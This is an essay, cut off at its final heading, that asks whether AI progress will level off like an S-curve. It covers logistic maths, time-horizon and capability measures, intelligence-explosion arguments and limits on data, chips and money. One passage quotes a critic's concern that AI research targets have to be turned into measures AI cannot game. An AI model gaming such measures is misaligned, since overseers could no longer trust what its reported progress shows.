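# Does AI follow an S-curve? Why many people say it does not, and whether they are right

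## What an S-curve is and what it is said to describe

An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. Biologists use S-curves to describe populations filling a habitat, and epidemiologists use them for the running total of cases in an epidemic. Innovation researchers use them to describe a technology that improves slowly while inventors learn, then rapidly, then levels off as the gains run out.

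Many people think artificial intelligence will be an exception, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do that work better. If this loop is strong enough, progress could speed up at the stage where other technologies slowed down, causing an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in AI ability. Other people expect AI to level off much as earlier technologies did, and some expect it to level off only far above human ability. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "S-curve" is used for several shapes and several kinds of chart.

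### The logistic equation and its rivals

The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic equation:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

The variable x is whatever is growing, such as the population of a country, and t is time, so dx/dt is how much x grows per unit of time. K is the ceiling, where the curve flattens. The letter r stands for the growth rate at the start, when x is tiny compared with K. (Writers on the intelligence explosion use r for the returns on research effort.) The term in brackets bends the curve, because x/K is the share of the ceiling that x has reached, and the growth rate falls in proportion to that share.

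Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, r(1 − x/K). When x is at 1% of the ceiling, this rate is still 99% of its starting value. It falls to 90% when x reaches 10% of the ceiling, and to 50% when x is halfway up.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with its starting value | Amount gained per year, compared with its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 4% |
| 10% | 90% | 36% |
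| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 36% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% |

"Slowing down" can therefore mean that the percentage growth rate is falling or that the amount gained per year is shrinking. The percentage rate falls from the start, but the yearly gain keeps rising until the inflection point, which is halfway up a logistic curve, and then shrinks.

Exponential growth follows the same equation without the bracketed term, dx/dt = rx. The growth rate stays at r, so the doubling time is constant. The two curves are very hard to tell apart early on, but the difference later becomes obvious. If both start at 1% of the ceiling with the same r, the exponential has reached 11% when the logistic curve reaches 10%, and 99% when the logistic curve reaches 50%.

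Hyperbolic growth is faster still, because the growth rate rises as the quantity rises. In the simplest case dx/dt = ax², where a is a constant, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next takes four, then two, then one, and infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years, at which point the formula reaches infinity. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case of superexponential growth, which is any growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

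Nothing physical reaches infinity. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss hyperbolic growth as a possible result of recursive self-improvement, but add that in finite systems frictions typically reduce the growth rate far before the singularity, which produces an S-shape. So a person can expect both an intelligence explosion and an S-curve. The curve would still rise slowly, then fast, then level off, but it would not be logistic, because a logistic curve's percentage growth rate only falls. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, list the Bass, Gompertz and logistic models as the usual tests for an S-shape. The inflection point of a Gompertz curve comes at about 37% of the ceiling, instead of halfway as on a logistic curve.

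### From populations to technologies

In the early nineteenth century, the standard model of unopposed population growth was exponential. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet knew that extending it indefinitely gave impossible numbers, so he asked a pupil, Pierre-François Verhulst, to look into the problem. Verhulst published his answer, the logistic curve, in three papers between 1838 and 1847 (Cramer 2003, *The origins and development of the logit model*). In this model, growth is proportional to both the existing population and the room that remains.

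The curve fitted past data well but gave poor estimates of the ceiling. Verhulst fitted it to the Belgian population in 1815, 1830 and 1845 and got a maximum of 6.6 million. A similar calculation for France gave 40 million. Cramer gives the actual populations at the time of writing as 10.2 million and 58.7 million. In 1847 Verhulst adjusted the correction term and got 9.5 million for Belgium, which is much closer. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University, who did not know of Verhulst's work, arrived at the same curve. It matched the American census from 1790 to 1910 but implied a ceiling of 197 million, which the United States passed long ago. One reason for the poor estimates is that the data covered too short a period, which Cramer calls hazardous in Verhulst's case. Another may be that K, the ceiling, is constant in the formula, while the number of people a country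 can support changes with its farming, industry and trade.

Chemists had meanwhile found that the same equation describes reactions in which the product speeds up the reaction and the supply of raw material is fixed. The spread of a new product or technology among its possible users, called diffusion, works in a similar way. Each person who owns a mobile phone gives others a reason to get one, while the number of people without one falls. Cramer lists this kind of market penetration among the logistic curve's current uses.

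Extending the S-curve from diffusion to technical performance was a larger step, because the mechanism is different. The best-known advocate of this version is Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant who set out the "technology S-curve" in a 1986 book. Gans, Kearney and colleagues summarise the reasoning in *Choosing Technology* (2020). Early research on a new technology goes into learning, experiments and failures, so performance hardly improves. Then firms start to exploit what they have learned, and each unit of research brings large gains. Finally, the technology approaches physical or architectural limits and the gains taper off. Unlike diffusion, this process involves no contagion and no fixed stock of users, so there is no particular reason for the curve to be logistic, or even smooth. When Sood and colleagues reviewed the earlier research, they found it inconclusive on whether technologies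 improve smoothly or in jumps.

Gans and colleagues add that the curve's shape depends partly on what firms choose to do. They compare two electric-car start-ups. Better Place took lithium-ion batteries roughly as they were and built stations for swapping them, while Tesla kept developing the batteries. Better Place went into liquidation in 2013 after more than $1 billion of investment, and the cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018. Two start-ups illustrate the claim but hardly test it. Still, they show the risk of judging a technology's limits by the record of one company that has stopped improving it.

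### What is on the axes

When people say that a technology "follows an S-curve", they may be referring to how good it is, how many people use it, or how much money goes into it. One of these can level off while another keeps growing. Airliner speeds, for example, levelled off in the 1960s, but the number of passengers has multiplied many times since.

The ceilings also differ. Adoption has an obvious one, since the share of people using something cannot exceed 100%. Spending has a looser one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI computing hardware has grown by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year over the last decade, and another decade at that pace would multiply it about 9,500 times. Physics or the design of the technology may also limit performance, but usually nobody knows in advance where that limit is. So even a sound argument that AI spending must flatten doesn't show that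 AI ability must flatten too.

The S-curve is still relevant to ability, but its shape depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Foster plotted performance against research effort, while most charts of AI progress plot it against time. The two charts would have the same shape if effort were spent at a constant rate, but effort in AI has been growing exponentially.

Suppose each tenfold increase in effort improves performance by the same amount. Plotted against effort, performance flattens severely, because each improvement takes ten times as much effort as the one before. But if effort rises tenfold every year, performance plotted against time is a straight line, with no sign of diminishing returns. If effort then grows more slowly, the line bends, even though the effort curve shows no new sign that the technology is nearing a limit.

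Figures from Genewein and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this. They multiply three yearly growth factors: 2.5 for investment, 1.5 for better hardware per dollar, and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. This is the yearly growth in what they call effective compute, the computing power available after counting better algorithms as if they were extra machines. If investment stopped growing and the other two factors stayed the same, effective compute would grow 4.5 times a year instead of 11.25. Assuming that each tenfold increase brings one step of progress, yearly progress would drop by a little under two fifths. The real drop would probably be larger, since algorithms improve partly because companies spend more on researchers and experiments. The assumption is also uncertain, because Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth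 in effective compute could bring anything from linear to exponential growth in ability.

### One generation or a whole field

A technology generation is one technical approach within a field, such as propellers or turbojets in aviation. A single generation can reach its limits while the field keeps improving, because another approach takes over. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander illustrates this with the airspeed record. He reads the record as three or four generations, each of which improved until it neared its limits and was replaced by a better one. The field's curve is a series of smaller S-curves, and its overall shape depends on how soon the next generation arrives and how much higher it reaches.

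The chain can also end. Alexander says the speed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h because ramjets had reached their technical limit and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop something better.

In AI, the boundaries between generations are a matter of judgment. Training ever larger language models to predict text could count as one generation and training them to reason at length before answering as another, although the second builds on the first. Evidence that one method is reaching its limits is evidence about the whole field only if no successor is ready. Genewein and colleagues accept that progress under the current paradigm may reach its limits by the end of this decade, but they treat a change of paradigm as a separate route to further progress.

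### Two measures of AI ability

AI ability is harder to measure than population or airspeed. The most common measure is the percentage score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks. Because this score cannot exceed 100%, its curve has to flatten near the top, however quickly the models keep improving. Two newer measures avoid this ceiling.

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. The testing organisation METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The time horizon measures difficulty, and the AI often finishes several times faster than the human would.

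METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates each model's time horizon. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's chance of success against task length, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The formula is the same as Verhulst's, but here it relates success to task length, so it implies nothing about whether progress over time is logistic. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

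A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, draws on 41 benchmarks and gives a model more credit for doing well on the harder ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one numerical scale, so that old and new models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

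The ECI has no maximum score, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points matched roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Steady progress of 5 points every seven months would therefore be a straight line on the index and exponential growth in the time horizon. If the pace fell to 5 points every fourteen months, the line would become half as steep, and many people would call that a slowdown. The time horizon would still grow exponentially, but it would take twice as long to double. Neither measure would be levelling off as an S-curve does, because that requires growth to keep shrinking towards zero.

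### The question in its exact forms

"Does AI follow an S-curve?" contains at least three questions. One is whether AI will level off at all, and there is little dispute that it will. Even Alexander, whose essay is an attack on people who use S-curves to dismiss AI forecasts, grants that no process can keep growing forever. But this agreement settles very little, because a ceiling slightly above today's systems and a ceiling a million times higher fit the same equation with a different K.

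Another question is whether AI will level off soon. Answering it requires specifying by what date and what would level off. That could be one technical approach or the whole field, measured by ability for a given amount of effort or by ability per year.

The remaining question is whether the ceiling lies below, near or far above human ability. "Far above" can be taken to mean superintelligence, which Genewein and colleagues describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. "Near" is harder to define because AI ability is so uneven. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Genewein and colleagues note that AI has recently found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, a basic operation of computing, so a ceiling below human ability is no longer plausible for some kinds of work. It is still plausible for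 others, and AI could level off above people in mathematics but below them in work that depends on years of familiarity with one workplace.

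## The case that AI is an exception

People can call AI an exception without believing that it will improve forever. Some expect the exponential growth of recent years to continue until AI is better than humans at nearly everything. Others expect growth to speed up in an intelligence explosion.

### Who holds the view, and how many

The best-known people who hold this view run AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that if the exponential continues, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years. He granted that this was not certain, but pointed to a record going back a decade. He also thought the forecast was probably too slow, because AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next models. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he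 expected "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the scaling laws, by which models improve predictably as they get more computing power, held for another year or two.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the use of AI tools in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He also called technological progress "one smooth curve" there, which is closer to steady exponential growth than to an explosion. By July 2026 he was saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", a loose term for the point at which AI surpasses humans, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, that people might soon build an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor.

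The idea also has support outside the companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion is possible. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, are co-authors, along with Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Forecasters disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project put it above 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), which is still high for an event with no precedent.

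The surveys of AI researchers as a group are several years old. The research group AI Impacts put the same argument to researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) shows that in all three years the median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that this was broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) shows wide disagreement in the 2016 survey: 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% thought the chances about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

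The same researchers also estimated how likely progress was to speed up dramatically once machines could outperform people at every task. Their median estimates were 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty. So the typical respondent took the feedback loop seriously but didn't expect a sudden jump. Only 15% of those contacted for the 2023 survey responded, and they did so before AI wrote most of the code at AI companies.

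More recently, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 of the interviews also included technical doubts about explosive growth. These numbers cannot be read as a poll, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, chose some for their published work on the subject, and found others through personal contacts.

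For the wider industry, investors and the public, "many people" is an impression that no figures support. The philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), says many people in AI and AI safety have settled on the view. The economics blogger Noah Smith calls it widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs, in his introduction to a sceptical essay by Ramez Naam, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), but neither he nor Williams gives a number. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* treats the trillions of dollars going into AI as a sign that the rest of the world has accepted the industry's bet. But spending is a poor measure of belief, because an investor can make money from data centres if AI merely becomes useful. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may also have no opinion about its limits.

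### The intelligence explosion argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965, in a passage reprinted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument assumes that each new machine would design a better one.

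"Unquestionably" is too strong, because every machine could improve on its designer while the improvements got smaller. If the first redesign added 10 units of ability, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on, the total gain would never exceed 20 units, and ability would level off. For an explosion, the improvements would have to grow, or stay the same size while arriving faster and faster, and Good's reasoning does not establish that either would happen.

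The modern version is meant to fill this gap with an argument about the supply of researchers. A technology levels off when each gain takes more research than the last and the research effort cannot grow fast enough to compensate. In most fields, expanding that effort means finding and training more people, which takes decades. In AI, the technology itself can supply the research labour. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Good's machine had to surpass humans at everything, but this loop only requires AI that is good at AI research.

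Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. After full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the American research workforce took seven decades to grow that much. Better software can also be used in the next round of research almost immediately, whereas factories first have to produce better hardware.

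O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues say in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that no previous technology could autonomously accelerate its own development in this way. They criticize the industry's pursuit of growth, so they have no obvious reason to flatter it. Chan and colleagues are more careful about the history. They point out that earlier technologies had feedback loops too, since better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. AI may differ in the share of the work it can take over.

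The share of the work a tool does limits how much it can speed up a project. Suppose a tool does half the work instantly and people do the other half at their usual pace. The project goes twice as fast, and it can't go any faster unless the tool takes on more of the work. If the tool does 90% of the work instantly, the project goes ten times as fast, and at 99% it goes a hundred times as fast. Design software left much of the work of making chips to engineers and factories, which limited how much it could speed up the process. AI might eventually do almost all the work of improving AI.

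By the same arithmetic, the case is weaker if AI cannot do the last 5% of the work, because that 5% then limits the whole process. Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks among the obstacles to an explosion, along with diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, and slow steps such as training runs that can last three months or more. They think automation could overcome these obstacles, but call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. The loop has started in a weak form. AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, and METR attributes most of a recent speed-up at the company to AI. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but they also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

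### Generality

The steam engine and electricity were also general-purpose technologies, meaning almost every industry could use them. But past technological revolutions mainly replaced physical labour, as O'Neill and colleagues note, while AI can replace writing, reasoning and problem-solving. On jobs, Amodei similarly suggests that AI may be a more general substitute for human thinking than earlier technologies were.

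This matters because a field needs new approaches to avoid levelling off. Unlike a ramjet, an AI system might help engineers to invent the approach that replaces it. It might also help with the chips, power stations and factories on which AI depends. Altman expects AI to help discover better algorithms and perhaps new kinds of computing hardware. He also imagines robots that build more robots and run the supply chains for data centres. If this worked, AI would help to raise several of the limits on its own progress at once.

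Another reason, which Patel gives in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), is that methods invented for one kind of task often work for others. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, then found wider uses for them. An AI that was exceptional only at AI research could therefore produce successors that were better at most things. Patel expects such systems to compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year.

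However, a new approach to AI may require a kind of originality that AI has not shown. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that current language models could not produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI superior to humans in general might not greatly speed up technological progress, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Generality is therefore a better reason to expect continued progress in software than in chip factories.

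### The record of failed forecasts

People have often predicted that AI progress was about to level off. Gary Marcus published his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Amodei says that the public decides every few months that AI is "hitting a wall", while the underlying technology keeps improving smoothly.

Expert forecasters have also underestimated AI's progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Williams cites this as a sign that people who expected fast progress have been more accurate. On its own it is weak evidence, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, and people remember the surprises. But there are other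 misses in the same direction, and Naam, who doubts there will be an explosion, concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast is more telling because she did not expect a slowdown. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. She had extended the existing exponential trend and added some margin in case it was speeding up. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours.

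Forecasts of AI progress are not always too low. In a survey about progress in 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. These results come from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which draws on a joint review with Epoch AI and the AI Digest. The participants already expected fast progress, and their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their success supports the trend they expected, but not a sharp acceleration beyond it.

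The failed forecasts of a plateau are limited evidence that AI is an exception. A technology on an S-curve would build up the same record in its early years, because every forecast that progress is about to level off is wrong until it does. The record is a good reason to distrust the next confident announcement of a plateau, but a poor guide to where the ceiling is.

The record persuaded Patel himself to change his mind. He had argued for a year and a half that AI lacked basic learning abilities and that this held back its usefulness. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

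Progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel recalls that in 2023 the models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Later in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

Patel thinks AI research will go the same way, because it also has many well-defined problems whose results a computer can check. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability, and that the ability matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that work rather than theory for its own sake.

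The comparison is plausible but incomplete. Once a proof is in the right form, a computer can check it with little computing power. Testing a new training method takes more, and results from small models may not hold for large ones. One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objected that much of the work is turning vague goals into measures that AI cannot game. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers have used that measure to guide the training of language models for years, so his answer is somewhat persuasive, but it covers only part of what they do.

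### Causes of the belief that are not arguments for it

AI companies have a commercial interest in the exception view because they depend on investors, who are easier to win over with a product that may soon improve itself than with one about to level off. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year. Other participants thought this gave the companies a reason to exaggerate. O'Neill and colleagues also see an ideological cause in effective accelerationism, a movement with a following in Silicon Valley that promotes fast and unconstrained technological development.

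People also pick up beliefs from those around them. Most of the company researchers interviewed saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles. Participants said that their colleagues tended to share their views, and that committed believers often left universities to join the companies. The view seems less common in some other countries. A professor from China said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and participants reported similar doubts in Germany and Britain. Williams also links the view to the rationalist and effective altruist communities, two overlapping movements that have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI.

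Sceptics face social pressure as well. One participant said an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers may also know things that academics do not, since they see new models first and have watched earlier objections fail. In either group, a motive for holding a belief does not refute it. Good published the intelligence explosion argument decades before anyone had shares in an AI company, and the companies' interests do not affect whether it is sound. Those interests are, however, a good reason to check the companies' figures against independent ones.

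Many people have probably met a simpler version of the idea through the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* helped to popularise the term. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that Kurzweil predicted AI would reach human level around 2029, and that progress would then accelerate until humans and computers essentially merged around 2045. The popular version became one of endless acceleration, with little attention to what would sustain it. The 2029 date looks much less strange now than it did in 2005, but even if AI does reach human level on schedule, that will not show that progress must keep accelerating until 2045.

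## The case that AI will follow the usual curve

People who expect AI to level off like earlier technologies give three main reasons, which support different conclusions. The first is that growth processes always seem to meet a limit, but this precedent implies only that AI will level off eventually. The second is that much of AI's progress has come from companies spending more each year on chips, power and data. That spending cannot keep growing so fast, which suggests a slowdown within years. The third is that people and organisations change slowly. This could delay AI's effects even if its abilities kept growing.

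### The argument from precedent

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from around 2023, argues that all exponential growth meets a constraint. Its first example is bacteria in a petri dish, which multiply exponentially until they reach the edge of the dish. Gautam Mukunda applies the idea to technology in a 2026 Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives republished. Steam replaced sail and transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and he thinks each followed an S-curve. In his view, AI looks like the ultimate revolution only because we are in the middle of it. Every technology that suddenly took off, he writes, "felt unique to the people living through it".

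Williams similarly argues that we should initially give an imminent intelligence explosion a low probability and ask for very strong evidence. Believers predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years, and events like that almost never happen. This is a good argument for caution, and it requires no knowledge of how AI is built.

However, we can know that a limit exists without knowing when growth will reach it. In Mukunda's own example, jet engines made flying affordable in the late 1950s, and worldwide passenger traffic grew by 14% a year for the next two decades. Someone who predicted in 1958 that air travel would level off would have been right, but traffic would first have grown almost fourteenfold. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* acknowledges that a limit which applies only after AI has used up the resources of the universe comes "a bit too late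 for us".

The point about feeling unique is also weaker than it looks. If people always think their own revolution is special, their thinking so is not evidence for or against it. The case for treating AI as an exception is that AI can do the research that improves AI, whereas a jet engine cannot design jet engines. A sceptic has to show that this difference is too small to matter, which a list of earlier technologies cannot do.

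Mukunda also argues that AI in particular is likely to hit a ceiling, because intelligence helps only so much with many problems. He cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that predicting a billiard ball's ninth collision would require accounting for the gravitational pull of the spectators, and predicting its 56th would require knowing the position of every particle in the observable universe. Financial markets are even harder to predict, because predictions change how the traders behave.

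No amount of intelligence removes these limits on prediction. They restrict what AI can achieve with its abilities in some areas, but they are weak evidence about how far those abilities can grow. Good billiards players win without predicting the 56th collision, and many valuable tasks, such as proving a theorem or finding a flaw in a program, don't involve predicting a chaotic system.

### AI's own winters

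Sceptics can also argue that AI could stall again because it has stalled twice before. Both times, after researchers had promised more than they could deliver, governments and companies cut their funding and interest in the field collapsed. Historians usually date these "AI winters" to about 1974–80 and 1987–2000.

A common reply is that the winters were slumps in money and enthusiasm while the technology kept improving, so they are hard to find in charts of what AI could do. Computer chess is the usual example. Programs kept getting stronger through both winters, with no clear break in their ratings, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, in the middle of the second winter.

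The reply is partly right, but chess is an example that favours it. Chess programs gained a great deal from faster computers, whose development the rest of the economy was paying for, so they could improve while AI research was short of money. Other branches of AI had no such help. Today's leading systems depend on data centres that companies build specially for AI, so a collapse in AI funding would reduce the supply of computing power as well as the number of researchers. A third winter could therefore slow progress more than the first two did.

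The two AI winters lasted roughly six and thirteen years, and progress resumed after both. A thirteen-year pause starting now would still make nearly every forecast of superintelligence by 2030 wrong. It would look like a flat stretch between two S-curves, and people living through it could not know how long it would last.

### Limits on data, chips, power and money

A more specific argument is that AI development will run out of inputs such as data and computing power. The most authoritative recent source for this argument is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. For the third report, published on 10 November 2026, a panel of 12 chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford concluded that scaling (building AI with ever more computing power and data) had driven the main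 advances of the past five years. The panel also concluded that scaling is now "running into data and compute constraints", according to the list of findings in Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*.

Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, gives more of the panel's reasoning. New high-quality data is running short, and computing power for the leading models costs too much. Investment in chips and data centres has surpassed earlier booms and is straining supplies of energy and fresh water. But the panel writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", and the benefits do not show up in national economic statistics or in companies' returns.

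The panel expects the next phase of AI to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason before they answer. In the terms used earlier, one technology generation is nearing its limits and another is taking over. The panel did not conclude that AI itself is levelling off. It called the pace of the past five years unprecedented, and expects the next five to be just as surprising if that pace continues. Wooldridge revisited the previous panel's 2021 forecasts when he presented the report at Stanford. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the university's page about the talk, lists among its questions why the field's own insiders underestimated how far scaling would go, and that record gives the panel good reason to be cautious about predicting when scaling will stop.

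#### Data

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* shows why data could be a serious limit. Suppose that developers have already trained their models on 10% of all books and web pages, a guess that keeps the arithmetic simple. Using the rest would give them ten times as much data. If each step of progress requires a tenfold increase, the remaining text would be enough for one more step.

More recent estimates of when the stock will run out vary widely. Data Stewards' *AI summer data winter* highlights a passage on "peak data" in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Some of the projections have high-quality human text running out as early as sometime between 2026 and 2032. 2026 is nearly over, and the leading models are still improving quickly.

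One way around the shortage is for models to learn more from each page. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that people learn from far less text than language models do, which proves that more efficient learning is possible. The post's author agreed that the section on algorithms was the weakest part of the argument. The other way is for AI to generate its own training data. The author accepts that this works for chess and Go, because a computer can simulate the whole game and play millions of rounds, but denies that it could work for the world at large, where testing an idea takes time and a simulation contains only what its makers already know.

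On this basis, the post predicted that AI would level off near the level of human knowledge, give or take a factor of ten. At most, it would resemble a very intelligent person who had memorised everything humans know. This forecast now looks too low for mathematics, where AI has proved things that no human had managed to prove. But mathematics is like chess in that a computer can check whether a proof is correct. The distinction between what a computer can check and what can only be tested in the real world has held up better than the forecast. It suggests that the shortage of data will matter less in mathematics and programming than in medicine or management.

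#### Chips and money

The same post predicted that computing power would stop growing quickly because Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was coming to an end. According to the post, most forecasters expected this by about 2025. The physical limits were real, but companies got around them by buying far more chips. Someone can therefore identify a real limit and still be wrong about whether it will slow AI down.

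Buying more chips also has a limit, and its timing is easier to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that investment in AI computing hardware is now 1% of world output. At the growth rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, about 2.5 times a year, that share would reach 2.5% after one year, 6% after two, 16% after three, 39% after four and 98% after five. If the true share were 0.1%, it would reach the same levels only two and a half years later. So this rate of growth almost certainly cannot continue far into the 2030s, and it will probably end sooner, because no country is likely to spend a sixth of its income on data centres.

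Investors may lose patience before then. Mukunda makes the optimistic financial case. The price of running a language model at a given level of performance has been falling by a median of 50 times a year, yet spending has risen because people find more uses for cheaper AI. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, more than tripling each year on average and growing faster than hardware investment. If the whole industry's revenue grew that fast for long enough, it would eventually cover the cost of its chips. The AI100 panel judges that it does not yet do so, and OpenAI's revenue alone does not show whether the industry is profitable.

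Local opposition is another obstacle. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in early November 2026. These votes make it slower and more expensive to add computing power, but they don't set a ceiling on it, because companies can build elsewhere in the country or abroad.

The argument from inputs therefore shows that one major source of progress will slow down, probably within about five years. It doesn't show that progress will stop, because better chips and algorithms would keep effective compute growing even if investment stopped rising. Those improvements would probably slow too, but they would have to slow a great deal before the curve looked flat.

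*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that a single constraint can end exponential growth. This is true only if nothing can replace the scarce input. People who think AI is an exception expect automated researchers to make up for missing money and data by finding better algorithms. Much then depends on whether those researchers arrive before spending stops growing. In the extrapolations that Chan and colleagues cite, AI carries out months-long research projects by mid-2028, perhaps only a year or two before the growth in spending has to end. If spending stalls first, the automated researchers will have fewer chips for their experiments than the optimists assume.

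### AI as a normal technology

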